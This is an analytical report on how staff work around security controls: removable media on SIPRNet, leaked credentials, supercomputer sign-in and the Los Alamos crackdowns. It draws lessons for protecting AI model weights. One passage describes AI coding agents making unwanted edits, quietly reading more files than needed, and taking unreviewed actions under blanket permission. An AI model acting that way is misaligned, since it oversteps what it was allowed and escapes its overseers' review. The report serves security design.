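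Developers who are tired of warnings may suppress them. Most participants wanted to set a particular warning aside for a while, but the tools tended to offer cruder options, such as switching off a whole category. One developer was reluctant to do that in case they forgot to switch it back on. Another wanted to record why a warning was harmless for now and what might make it a problem later. Switching off a category hides real faults of that kind along with the false alarms.

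Johnson and colleagues did not follow anyone through all these steps, and the tools searched for faults in general, not only security ones. But the sequence resembles the way people learn to click through browser warnings, and it could also occur with egress controls at an AI company. If an alarm went off whenever someone exported a large file, researchers who export measurements every day would ask for an exemption for their results folder. The alarm would then miss a checkpoint saved there.

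Programmers can also ignore warnings that are correct. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, studied nine people with experience of the programming language C. CHERI is a hardware design that limits which parts of memory each part of a program can reach, and stops the program if it exceeds those limits. Participants had to adapt an 89-line program that produced two warnings. The program would crash if run, but five participants were confident that it would work, one of them reasoning that "they are warnings".

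All nine participants removed the first warning, but only six solved the second problem. Changing one part of the code made the second warning disappear without removing the fault. Most participants understood the theory behind CHERI but could not turn it into a fix, and several tried changes at random. One admitted to "charging around just hoping to change things". Stricter enforcement would not have helped them, because they were already trying to comply. A company that measured compliance by counting warnings might have recorded some failed repairs as successes.

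The same people also reviewed four proposed code changes, three sound and one faulty. Seven people rejected the faulty change, but only three, four and six accepted the sound ones. They had not seen the rest of the code, which made the task harder than an ordinary review. The result still suggests that under two-party authorization, a second person who does not fully understand a request may refuse legitimate work, which adds friction without improving security.

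### Tools for storing secrets

Software often needs passwords and access keys, which programmers call *secrets*. Pasting a secret into the code is easy, but it exposes the secret to anyone who obtains the code. Secret-management tools keep secrets in a central store and pass them to a program when it runs.

In *It Should Be Easy but* (2025), Neil, Mungara and colleagues watched 21 computer science master's students each use one of three such tools. All but one had handled secrets in a company before. The first task was to move a secret out of a Python file into the store and retrieve it. The second was to pass the secret to the program, which could be done with a single command.

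| | Store and retrieve the secret | Pass it to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 30 minutes | 21 | 18 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Consulted other sources | 2 | 12 |
| Tried a method the instructions did not recommend | 7 | 14 |

The average for the second task includes 30 minutes for each of the three people who did not finish. The shorter task was harder because of its documentation, which 17 participants said contributed to their difficulties. The tools' manuals explained the command with examples for other programming languages, and any Python examples were where people did not expect them. One participant thought part of an example for different software was a necessary part of the command.

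The unrecommended methods that Neil and colleagues call "workarounds" were not security workarounds, because nobody had forbidden them. The study is better evidence of how people who want to comply can fail. Participants had little reason to rush, because the researchers paid them by the half-hour. A programmer with a deadline might give up sooner and leave the password in the code.

### AI coding assistants

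The secret-management study did not allow participants to use generative AI. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them program with an AI assistant that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three tasks, one of which was to write code that lets users update their profiles. None of the tasks mentioned security.

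The paper reports that none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, although one passage implies that two did. Some of the engineers had just discussed relevant risks in the interview. Here the engineers were like clients who forget to ask a freelancer for secure storage.

Only two engineers caught security problems that the task description had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other asked whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant identified another type of attack. The two differed in experience, and more experienced engineers did no better overall, but 14 people are too few to rule out an effect. One engineer also said the result would not have been good enough for a real job. Newer AI models may add protections without being asked, in which case the engineers'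 omissions would matter less.

Three of the 15 participants were machine learning engineers, and only two of them did a programming task. One of the two admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and overlooking security. The same engineer was alarmed to discover that the assistant could run commands on the computer, and wanted to approve every change it made. Three people are too few to show what is typical of the profession, but this engineer's caution varied with the risk.

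When AI agents write most of the code, programmers avoid much of the friction that these studies describe. An agent can search a poor manual or check a thousand warnings without using up anyone's compliance budget. Programmers instead face friction when they decide what the agent may do and review its work. If an agent asks for permission 60 times in an afternoon and each request takes 20 seconds to consider, the requests take up 20 minutes, or two-thirds of the 30-minute daily budget in the earlier example.

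The engineer could avoid those 20 minutes by giving the agent permission for everything. If company rules forbade this, it would be a more far-reaching workaround than most. Someone who borrows a colleague's login usually has a particular task in mind, but an agent with permission for everything can take thousands of actions that nobody has considered individually. If the engineer has access to model weights, the agent may have it too.

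Some of the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents instead. One removed an agent's permission to change files after it repeatedly made unwanted edits. Another wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent before starting work. Like employees who practice shadow security, these engineers devised their own precautions without guidance from their employers, but they had no official measure to replace. The first engineer had a practical reason to restrict the agent, because unwanted edits interfere with the primary task. An agent that quietly reads more files than it needs doesn't interfere in this way, so engineers have less reason to restrict it.

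## Incident reports on removable media and copied data

Isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet, have some of the strictest security controls that ordinary staff work under. The American military runs one called SIPRNet for secret information. In 2011 it linked about 2,000 sites and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the Defense Department, according to the *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) by Takai and Ferguson, two senior department officials. These users still had to exchange files with people on other networks, and often did so with *removable media*, meaning portable storage such as memory sticks, discs and external drives.

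### The 2008 infection and the ban on memory sticks

In 2008 someone in the Middle East used a memory stick to move data from an unclassified military network to a classified one, and a malicious program travelled with it. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said that until then the department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks (CHDS). He wrote that the program spread undetected and created a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to servers under foreign control (Associated Press, 2010).

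Lynn blamed foreign spies. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that some of the troops who had worked to contain the program doubted this, because the program was a variant of a fairly harmless worm that was already three years old. Both sides agreed that removable media had spread it. Carrying files on a memory stick was common practice at the time, so the person who brought the worm in that way was probably not working around anything.

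In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned memory sticks, camera cards and some other removable media. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) called the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable. Staff still had files to move, and they found other methods. "People have trained themselves," said Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, who expected that some units would not want the sticks back. Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, quotes this as a sign of success. Mauney did not say whether staff had switched to approved network folders, which would be a success, or to something else.

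The command relaxed the ban in February 2010. Units could use USB sticks for essential operations if the government had bought the devices, an approving official had agreed, and special equipment had scanned them for malicious software. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq came first. The command also planned random audits of users and drives.

Staff received conflicting accounts of this change. Route Fifty reported that the department had lifted the ban. U.S. Strategic Command publicly corrected another publication that had reported the same thing, saying the order was "not a repeal". The Air Force kept its own ban until it had written its own guidelines (Hoggatt, 2010, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*). A member of the Air Force who plugged in a thumb drive that March might have believed the rules allowed it.

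### The files that left on discs

Later in 2010, WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of classified American documents. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from SIPRNet. Manning meant to disclose the documents, so this was not a workaround, but she used a route the military had left open for other people's work. Memory sticks had been blocked for some time, so Manning copied the files onto CDs, as Thomas Ferguson told a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2011.

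Ferguson said of the open route, "we took a risk". Forces in the war zone had to move information quickly between networks of different classification, and between American systems and those of allies. Many agencies in the United States had closed off their computers' ports a decade or more earlier, but the department let deployed units keep using removable media. It had begun installing monitoring software in 2008, which by the time of the leak covered about 40% of systems in the continental United States and none in the war zone, where systems were too varied for a quick installation. Two internal studies after the leak found that deployed units relied too heavily on removable media.

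The earlier rules mainly addressed incoming malicious software. A virus scan doesn't stop someone from taking out a genuine document, and a ban on memory sticks does little if people can use discs instead.

Isolating a system removes the network route for data, but people still need to transfer files. Security then depends on who may copy files, what they may copy, and who checks. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, said that an isolated training system still needs security updates and training data brought in, and that somebody has to take the finished model out. Nevo considered isolation worthwhile anyway because it makes an attack much harder.

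### Transfer stations and designated staff

In December 2010 the US military ordered its staff to stop using removable media on SIPRNet. It acknowledged in the order that the resulting difficulties "could impede timeliness on mission execution", and threatened offenders with court-martial, CBS News reported. By the following March the Defense Department had disabled copying to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The remaining 12%, mostly in war zones, could still copy data under strict controls, such as designated transfer stations that required two people. On machines with the new monitoring software, the department could see every copy as it happened and every blocked attempt.

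Ferguson told the senators that with transfer stations and a two-person rule, forces could "still move at the same speed". He gave no timings, and most of the changes were only a few months old. Whether he was right would depend on how many stations a unit had. If 40 people each needed to make one ten-minute transfer a day, a single station would be busy for six hours and 40 minutes, and people arriving at busy times would have to queue. Because each transfer occupies two people, the transfers would also take more than 13 hours of staff time. A second station would shorten the queue but not reduce the staff time.

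The other change was to let only named people make transfers. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* shows how this worked at contractors. A company first had to suspend all transfers from SIPRNet until the service approved its procedures. It then listed the employees who needed to copy data and obtained a letter from its government customer accepting the risk. For each transfer, it logged the time, the document's subject and size, the computer, who made the copy and who wanted it.

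After an incident, such a log lets an investigator see who took what. But the company needed a new letter each time another employee needed permission, which creates the same kind of wait that led newcomers at the energy company Kirlappos studied to borrow logins. Designated staff also have to understand what they are copying. On the DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), the manager acknowledges that the job requires knowledge of classification and careful review, and promises to order transfers "only when absolutely necessary".

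CNSS's *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010) similarly restricted removable media to work that required them, "and not simply for convenience". People were supposed to use secure shared folders, web portals or controlled links between networks wherever possible. If they needed a memory stick, they had to scan it, encrypt it, and check on a separate, unconnected computer that it held only the necessary files. Before using the stick to carry anything back the other way, they had to erase and rescan it. Each step counters a known risk, but someone with a report due in an hour may find it hard to tell whether the stick is necessary or just convenient.

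The department still requires these controls. A June 2026 version of its inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), requires inspectors to confirm that SIPRNet machines cannot write to removable media by default and that a senior official has approved everyone who transfers data. Audits give a better idea than the checklist of what staff do in practice.

### What auditors found

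Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million sensitive and classified documents. The agency responded with 40 security projects, and the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of them in 2016. One of the seven was meant to reduce the number of *data transfer agents*, the people authorised to move data with removable media.

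The NSA did not know how many agents it had started with, because it had kept the list by hand and the file became corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2014 it made everyone who wanted the role apply for it. The number of applications was lower than the agency's unsupported estimate of the old total, so it declared the reduction complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily for the next 12 months. The agency also removed privileges from some administrators and other privileged users and made them reapply, but the total number of privileged users kept rising.

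The numbers are redacted in the published audit, so the growth may have been small. The auditors blamed poor planning and recommended more consistent approval decisions. The NSA replied that its needs changed daily with world events. Both explanations could be true. If people need to transfer files and approval is the only legitimate way to do it, managers will tend to approve more people.

A calculation in Nevo's interview suggests why the number of people with access matters. If 50 people can each read a model's weights, and each has a 98% chance of never leaking them, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, assuming they act independently. With ten people, it is about 82%. Having fewer transfer agents therefore reduces the risk from insiders but lengthens queues, which gives everyone else more reason to bypass them. Requiring two people for each transfer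 also reduces the risk, because a thief would then need an accomplice or a careless partner. The NSA had only partly introduced its two-person rule for data centres, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017).

A later audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), examined five of the 104 sites that handled technical information about American missile defences. At one site, a security manager said that staff encrypted less than 1% of the controlled but unclassified information on removable media. The manager said that old systems could not handle encryption, there was no money for the software, and the available software did not always work with the department's own. Officials elsewhere did not know that they had to encrypt removable media, or that they could. The Air Force had offered a standalone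 encryption tool to the whole department since 2013.

Some sites also could not record how much data each person copied, so a large theft might have looked like an ordinary week's work.

A security control can lapse after a repair. In one case, auditors found a server cabinet unlocked despite a sign saying that the door must stay locked. Network staff had finished fixing a fault but had not told the assistant security manager, who would have locked the cabinet.

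### John Deutch's home computers

Classified work can also end up outside an isolated network because someone does it on another computer. John Deutch, who directed the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996, wrote highly classified documents on home and office computers connected to the internet. The main account is the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000). Wolfson (2000) reported that investigators found Deutch knew the rules.

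Deutch had a real need to work outside the office. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *CIA suspends former director's security clearances* (1999), he said it had been "absolutely necessary" to work at home and while travelling. The approved route was to use computers designated for classified material, but using his ordinary computers was easier.

But Deutch also told the inspector general that he had deliberately avoided the agency's network so that other CIA officials could not open his files, according to Inside Defense. This was a form of shadow security that protected the files from colleagues but exposed them to anyone who could break into a home computer over the internet. A faster or more portable classified computer would have met Deutch's need to travel, but he might still have refused to use it if colleagues could read his files there.

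The Department of Defense Inspector General found that Deutch had done the same in two earlier posts at the Pentagon, where he kept a daily journal containing classified information. CIA technicians eventually discovered the files. The agency found no evidence that national security information had been lost, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute in April 1999. That August the CIA (1999) suspended Deutch's security clearances, more than two and a half years after he had left the job. The inspector general criticised officials for not pursuing the matter hard enough. Junior staff who followed the case could reasonably have concluded that punishment was slow and uncertain, at least for a director.

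### Code pasted into a chatbot and an over-broad link

Samsung's semiconductor division began letting its engineers use ChatGPT in March 2023 and warned them not to enter confidential information. Within about three weeks, staff had entered such information three times, according to the magazine Economist Korea. One engineer pasted in faulty source code to find a fix, another wanted to improve a program for identifying defective equipment, and a third person used the chatbot to turn a recorded meeting into minutes. They could have used colleagues or internal tools for all of this, but the chatbot answered in seconds.

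Samsung noticed quickly and limited the length of prompts, which makes it harder to paste a long program but still leaves room for a short secret. In May it banned generative AI tools on company devices. By then the material was on another company's servers, where Samsung could not delete it. The engineers had used a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose, and nothing on the screen distinguished permitted uses from forbidden ones.

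Microsoft's case lasted much longer. In 2020 some of its AI researchers published image-recognition models for anyone to download and included a link to the company's cloud storage. The link gave full control over an entire storage account holding 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The researchers could have limited the link to the model files and made it read-only. The security company Wiz discovered the exposure in June 2023, almost three years later, and Microsoft disabled the link within two days. Microsoft said no customer data had been exposed.

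Wiz pointed out that the link also allowed changes, so an outsider could have altered the models as well as read the files. The researchers may have misunderstood the settings or chosen the broadest ones to save time. Either way, they were trying to share files that the company wanted shared, and the danger came from other files in the same account. An AI company could have the same problem if it stored checkpoints in the same account as measurements that its researchers send to outside collaborators.

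### Credentials exposed by AI companies

Credentials such as passwords and access keys are only a few characters long, so limits on the size of outgoing files do not stop them. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI published a working access key in code on GitHub. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 60 models, some of them unreleased and some apparently adapted for use at SpaceX and Tesla. The employee's reason for including the key is not public. Developers are normally supposed to use a secret-management tool like those in Neil and colleagues' study, but pasting the key into the code is quicker.

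GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, emailed the employee about the xAI key at the beginning of March. The key still worked at the end of April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. An alert sent only to the person who made the mistake depends on that person understanding it and having time to act.

In November 2025 Wiz reported that 65% of the 50 leading private AI companies it examined had leaked working credentials on GitHub. One leaked credential gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz sells security products, but it checked that the credentials were genuine. The figure counts companies rather than employees, so one careless programmer among thousands is enough to put a company in the 65%.

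Most keys of this kind let a person use a model without obtaining its weights, and the company can cancel them. A key to the weights' storage is much more dangerous, because cancelling it does not retrieve copies already made. The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work also used an access key, so a key can be the easier route for insiders as well as outsiders.

### What is known about motive

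*Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo et al., 2011) tried to explain why employees knowingly break security rules without meaning harm. Its survey asked employees about their intentions in hypothetical situations.

People were more willing to break a rule if it would help them do their job, if their workgroup accepted it, and if it fitted their self-image. They were less willing if they saw a security risk. Their attitude towards the security policy and the punishment they expected had no significant effect, which is consistent with Trang and Brendel's finding that deterrence has a weaker link with non-malicious behaviour. The result about self-image is less familiar. Engineers who take pride in getting things done may be more likely than those who take pride in being careful to see a workaround as part of being good at the job.

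Surveys of intentions don't show what people actually do, and collections of real incidents disagree about how often insiders mean harm because they cover different kinds of incident. The Ponemon Institute surveys organisations about incidents involving insiders. Its 2025 study, sponsored by a security company, attributed just over half of them to negligence or mistakes and about a quarter to malice. Most of the rest involved outsiders who had tricked an employee or stolen their credentials. The best-known academic collection, at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, consists largely of fraud, theft and sabotage because it has relied heavily on court records, and prosecutors rarely charge someone for an act like emailing a spreadsheet home to finish it.

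Neither collection gives the share of incidents caused by workarounds. In the Ponemon figures, "negligence" covers both accidentally attaching the wrong file and knowingly using a personal account because the official system is slow, although the two need different remedies.

### Why incidents cannot be turned into rates

An incident shows that staff can copy data by a particular route, but incident counts don't show how often they do. Suppose staff at one company make 10,000 forbidden copies a year and one in 10,000 is discovered, while staff at another make 100 and one in 100 is discovered. The second company monitors staff more closely, so both would record one incident a year even though forbidden copying is a hundred times as common at the first. If the second company improved its monitoring further, it would record more incidents even if its staff behaved no differently.

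The cases above came to light for reasons largely unrelated to how common the behaviour was. Manning's copying became public because WikiLeaks published the documents. Wiz found Microsoft's link because it was searching the internet for exposed storage. A researcher who copied a checkpoint to a personal drive, used it for an afternoon and deleted the copy would probably not appear in any collection of incidents.

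Famous cases are also unusually serious. Newspapers report a CIA director's home computer or 38 terabytes of exposed files, but not an engineer who carries a harmless test file on an unapproved USB stick. Estimates based on such reports would therefore greatly overstate the danger of the average workaround and understate the number of workarounds.

The monitoring software on SIPRNet could provide some of the missing information, because it records ordinary copies and blocked attempts as well as incidents. An AI company with similar records could calculate the number of blocked attempts per thousand approved transfers and check whether it rose before deadlines. But the records would cover only monitored machines, so they would not have included Deutch's files, which he wrote on other computers.

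## Research computing and scientists' responses to security controls

Scientists who use supercomputers work more like machine learning researchers than clinicians or soldiers do. They write much of their own software, move files that can be terabytes in size, and often choose the next calculation only after seeing the last result. Hundreds of people may share one supercomputer, which is a cluster of many computers joined by a very fast network. Students and visitors need accounts, as do permanent staff. At the University of Bath in Britain, half of the Balena cluster's 400 users in 2020 were students, according to *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026).

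Scientists also expect to share their work, which conflicts with security. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), a report on an American weapons laboratory, former members of Congress Baker and Hamilton wrote that good science requires open access to information and free debate, while good security limits access and divides information into small parts.

Universities usually have less to lose from a breach than AI companies. Bath's policy was to keep sensitive data off Balena, so its users had less reason to put up with inconvenient security controls than people who handle model weights.

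### The intrusions of 2020

Researchers usually log in to clusters remotely through a system called SSH. Typing a password for every login and file transfer is tedious, so many use an SSH key instead. The user puts the public half of the key on each machine they want to reach and keeps the private half on their own computer, ideally protected by a passphrase. But the software accepts a blank passphrase, and the cluster's administrator cannot tell who has left it blank.

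In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. According to Furnass (2020), in *Securely accessing remote Linux machines*, they had apparently obtained the keys of researchers with accounts on several clusters and used them to move between those clusters. Davenport notes that heavy users get accounts on as many machines as they can. A carelessly stored key therefore endangered every cluster that accepted it.

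Davenport led Bath's response. The university took Balena offline on 13 May and restored it on 22 May. When staff at another supercomputer suggested disabling all SSH keys, Davenport noted that this would cause "significant user friction". Bath required everyone active on Balena during the attack to change their university password. Davenport decided against a reset for all 25,000 users of the university's systems, who were about to start online exams.

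The administrators had themselves put off security work so that research could continue. Calculations on Balena could run for a week, so clearing the machine of jobs before an update took a week or more. Bath therefore updated it only about once a year. Davenport thinks the intruders exploited a previously unknown flaw, in which case more frequent updates would not have kept them out.

*Improved grid security posture through multi-factor authentication*, by Hazlewood, Kovatch and colleagues, describes how intruders had already exploited reusable passwords across a network of American research computers in 2004 and 2005. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020) identified weak sign-in and widespread careless handling of SSH keys as the two core problems behind the European intrusions.

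When Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, came back online on 21 May, it began requiring both a password and an SSH key with a passphrase, Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported. ARCHER's staff could not check that everyone had set a passphrase, but the system could reject logins without the password, so the password requirement worked even if some users had no passphrase.

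### How multi-factor sign-in affected users

*Multi-factor sign-in* requires a second proof of identity besides a password or key, such as a code from a phone, which makes a stolen password much less useful. The University of Florida's *Authentication With MFA* reports a 99.7% drop in compromised accounts since the university adopted it. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but few other changes could explain such a large drop.

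Login controls are difficult for scientists mainly because programs as well as people log in to clusters. When the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany reopened its supercomputers in mid-June 2020, it did not allow SSH keys. KIT (2020) acknowledged that this severely restricted researchers, who could no longer connect the machines to their automated workflows. By mid-August it had restored keys in two forms. People can use a key to run any command if they also enter a code, which they need to do at most once an hour. Programs can use a key without a code, but only to run a single command that the operators have approved in advance.

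If entering a code takes 15 seconds, a person who works on the cluster for eight hours a day spends about two minutes entering codes. Before August, though, scientists had no approved way to run an automated workflow through the cluster.

Particle physicists had the same problem. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), written for two large experiments at CERN, explains that the physicists would ideally submit all their calculations automatically. Some supercomputing centres let them do this by accepting a key and a connection from a known address instead of a code. Others did not, which made them harder to use. If an AI company's researchers rely on AI agents to run experiments, the company will constantly have to choose whether to allow this kind of automated access.

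The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California introduced multi-factor sign-in more gradually, making it optional in 2018 and compulsory for most users at the start of 2019. In a presentation before the change, NERSC (2018) acknowledged users' fear that the requirement would wreck their progress. The center offered a tool called sshproxy, which gives a user an SSH key after a single multi-factor sign-in. The key expires after 24 hours, which preserves most of the convenience for users and limits the use of a stolen key to at most a day.

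NERSC's *2018 User Survey Results* give one of the few measurements of how such a change affects scientists. Overall satisfaction fell from 6.38 to 6.22 on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant drop. Some of the 577 respondents complained about the new requirement, and one called it a pain, "but not so much of a pain that it hurts my work".

NERSC did not know how much of the drop in satisfaction was due to multi-factor sign-in. More than a third of the suggestions for improvement concerned long queues, small allocations of computing time and similar problems. The sign-in requirement also took effect while the survey was running, so comparing answers from before and after that date would have been more informative. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of workarounds, because users had to sign in the new way whether they liked it or not, and the survey would not have revealed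 whether they shared the resulting keys.

*What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, NERSC's account of the change, describes the most difficult challenges as "largely social rather than technical". When the Jefferson Lab in Virginia was considering a similar rule, Hansen (2022) told fellow physicists in *Plans for multi-factor authentication for ifarm* that the rule would end login with SSH keys, but that the decision to go ahead would depend partly on their feedback.

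### The Science DMZ

Firewalls obstructed scientists in a less visible way, by slowing down large transfers. A firewall inspects traffic entering or leaving a network, and one designed for email and web pages may drop some *packets*, the small pieces in which data travels, when a huge file arrives at high speed. The usual transfer method, called TCP, slows down sharply whenever a packet goes missing. It then speeds up a little with each round trip between sender and receiver, so it recovers slowly over long distances. For older versions of TCP, the highest average speed is roughly:

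speed = (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √share of packets lost)

Suppose a firewall drops one packet in 10,000 and each packet carries 1,460 bytes. Within a city, where a round trip might take one millisecond, the formula gives 146 megabytes per second, and a terabyte arrives in about two hours. Across the United States, where a round trip might take 80 milliseconds, it gives 1.8 megabytes per second, and the same terabyte takes more than six days. A 10-gigabit connection that dropped no packets could deliver it in about 13 minutes over either distance.

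ESnet (2014), the US Energy Department's network for science, concluded from measurements that high performance is "essentially impossible" beyond metropolitan distances when packets are lost. Eli Dart, an ESnet engineer, had proposed a solution in 2010 called the *Science DMZ*, a separate network zone for large research transfers. In a later talk, *The Science DMZ*, Dart (2013) listed conventional security tools and policies among the things that prevented scientists from moving data fast enough.

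A Science DMZ sits near the edge of an organisation's network, so research data can reach it without crossing the main firewall, which still protects ordinary office computers. It contains specialised transfer computers and instruments that detect lost packets. Its security comes from limiting the computers there to services for moving scientific data, each with its own access rules. ESnet (2019) recommends admitting traffic only from known partners and argues that the Science DMZ's limited scope makes it easier to grant exceptions to the general security policy.

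The faulty firewall in the example above has almost the same effect as the egress control described earlier, under which a terabyte took more than eleven days to leave. Universities built Science DMZs to remove such delays, but an AI company would impose them deliberately. Its researchers may have the same objections if the limit also slows transfers of their training data and results. The company could put public datasets in a separate fast zone, with no connection to the systems that store weights, and keep the limit for everything else.

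### Rules for protected research data

Many researchers also work with data they are not allowed to share, such as patients' genomes. The US standard *NIST SP 800-171* sets out how universities and companies must protect certain sensitive government information. One version has 110 requirements and a newer one has 97, including requirements for access, encryption and monitoring. From 25 January 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) extended the standard to researchers who use human genomic data from its controlled repositories. These researchers must attest that their institution's systems meet the standard, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

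The NIH announced the change only six months before it took effect. CASC, a coalition of research computing centres, says in its guidance *NIST SP 800-171* (2025) that a university needs at least a year to build its own compliant system. More than half of the coalition's members adapted a system they already had for medical records. Cloud services are quicker to set up, but studies that CASC cites found them three to eight times as expensive as running a supercomputer on site. The NIH refused to postpone the deadline, but it allowed institutions that had done their best to miss some requirements if they had a plan to fix the gaps.

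The coalition later commented on a proposal to apply the standard more widely. CASC's *Response to NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026) argues that the standard suits office computers better than clusters. The standard requires all visitors to be escorted, which is hardly practical where researchers collect data in a busy clinic. CASC also complains that the repositories' instructions often omit the technical details needed to reach the data from inside secure workspaces, which deliberately restrict outside connections. It thinks better instructions would stop researchers from trying to get the data outside a secure environment.

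If that happens, the researcher has permission to use the data and a secure place to use it, and uses a workaround only because the manual lacks an address. CASC does not report how often this happens. Its members would have to pay for compliance, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulties.

Health services and statistical offices often keep sensitive records in a *secure data environment*, where approved researchers can analyse the records but not remove them. Staff may check results before release, because a table cell that covers only one or two people could identify them. This *output checking* resembles a review of the measurements that a researcher wants to take out of a weight enclave.

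CASC's members also complained that they did not know how far they had to summarise protected data before sharing or publishing it, and they wanted examples of acceptable tables. A clear threshold, such as a minimum number of people per cell, would let researchers prepare results that are likely to be approved. If they have to guess, they may wait days for a refusal and then start again. These complaints identify plausible causes of delay, but they do not show how many projects researchers postponed or abandoned because of the rules.

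### The crackdowns at Los Alamos

America's nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer comparison with AI companies in one important respect, because their scientists work with information that is extremely valuable to an adversary and that nobody can take back after a leak.

In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico noticed that two hard drives with sensitive nuclear weapons information were missing from a vault. The rules required them to report this within eight hours, but senior managers did not find out for more than three weeks. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, still inside the secure area. The laboratory was already under pressure after the investigation of one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, and the Energy Department had introduced lie-detector tests and a "zero tolerance" policy for security lapses.

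Baker and Hamilton reviewed the incident for the government, interviewing dozens of people and meeting twice with laboratory staff. They concluded that morale and productivity had been devastated. FBI agents had moved into the offices, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Rules changed often and without consultation. Some scientists could not run programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because they were not allowed to leave the computer unattended.

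The crackdown also discouraged people from reporting problems. One employee said that officials had encouraged staff to report more violations, then "started coming after us" when the number of recorded incidents rose sharply. Another had been willing to work with the security department but was now too scared. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending zero tolerance so that staff could report mistakes without fear of undue reprisals.

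This evidence of harm is vivid but imprecise. The staff who spoke came from the groups most affected by the investigation, and a recent wildfire had also damaged morale. One said the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the computing specialists in three years, but the Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) attributed an exodus from the main computer science group to better-paid private-sector jobs.

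The second crackdown stopped work directly. In July 2004, a student was partially blinded in a laser accident and two classified computer disks appeared to be missing. The director, Pete Nanos, suspended all but critical activities and threatened to dismiss anyone who refused to follow the stricter rules. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, records how long the suspension lasted.

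| Risk level | Activities | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Between late August and November 2004 |
| High, including work with classified disks | 18 | Between October 2004 and February 2005 |

The laboratory estimated that the suspension cost $121 million, and the agency that oversaw it gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO could not determine the actual cost because the laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on the suspension. Visiting scientists lost at least 135 days of experiments with the laboratory's powerful magnets, and one facility that X-rays test explosions fell six months behind. But managers told GAO that almost all important programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

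Investigators found that the two disks had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Investigators also found severe security weaknesses, and reviews during the suspension identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns.

Neither crackdown ended security breaches. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006, the latest in a series of incidents over almost a decade. There might have been more breaches without the crackdowns, but this can't be determined from the number of recorded incidents, because frightened staff may report fewer of them.

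### Scientific needs or disregard for security

Scientists may resist security controls to protect their ability to work, or because they care too little about security. These causes call for different remedies, and checking whether the scientists had a reasonably quick way to comply can help tell them apart.

The Karlsruhe researchers whose automated workflows stopped and the Los Alamos scientists whose programs ran too long had legitimate objections, and better training would not have helped them. Some NERSC users responded cooperatively, which suggests that scientists will accept a control once its designers have dealt with the worst of the friction.

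Other cases are harder to excuse. The student in the laser accident was not wearing the required eye protection, though goggles take seconds to put on. Protecting an SSH key with a passphrase takes little more effort, although some researchers may not have understood the risk. GAO described a long-standing attitude at Los Alamos that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. An earlier government panel, which Baker and Hamilton cite, had examined about 115 reports on the weapons laboratories from 1979 to 1999 and found chronic security problems throughout, which resentment of the later crackdowns cannot explain.

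The late report of the missing drives fits both explanations. Some Los Alamos employees argued that the drives were not missing until they had checked whether another laboratory had borrowed them. Baker and Hamilton thought this showed that employees did not understand or respect the rules. But an employee who expected a criminal investigation would also have had a strong reason to keep looking before telling anyone. Reporting a loss took little time but could put a career at risk, so a shorter report form would not have solved the problem.

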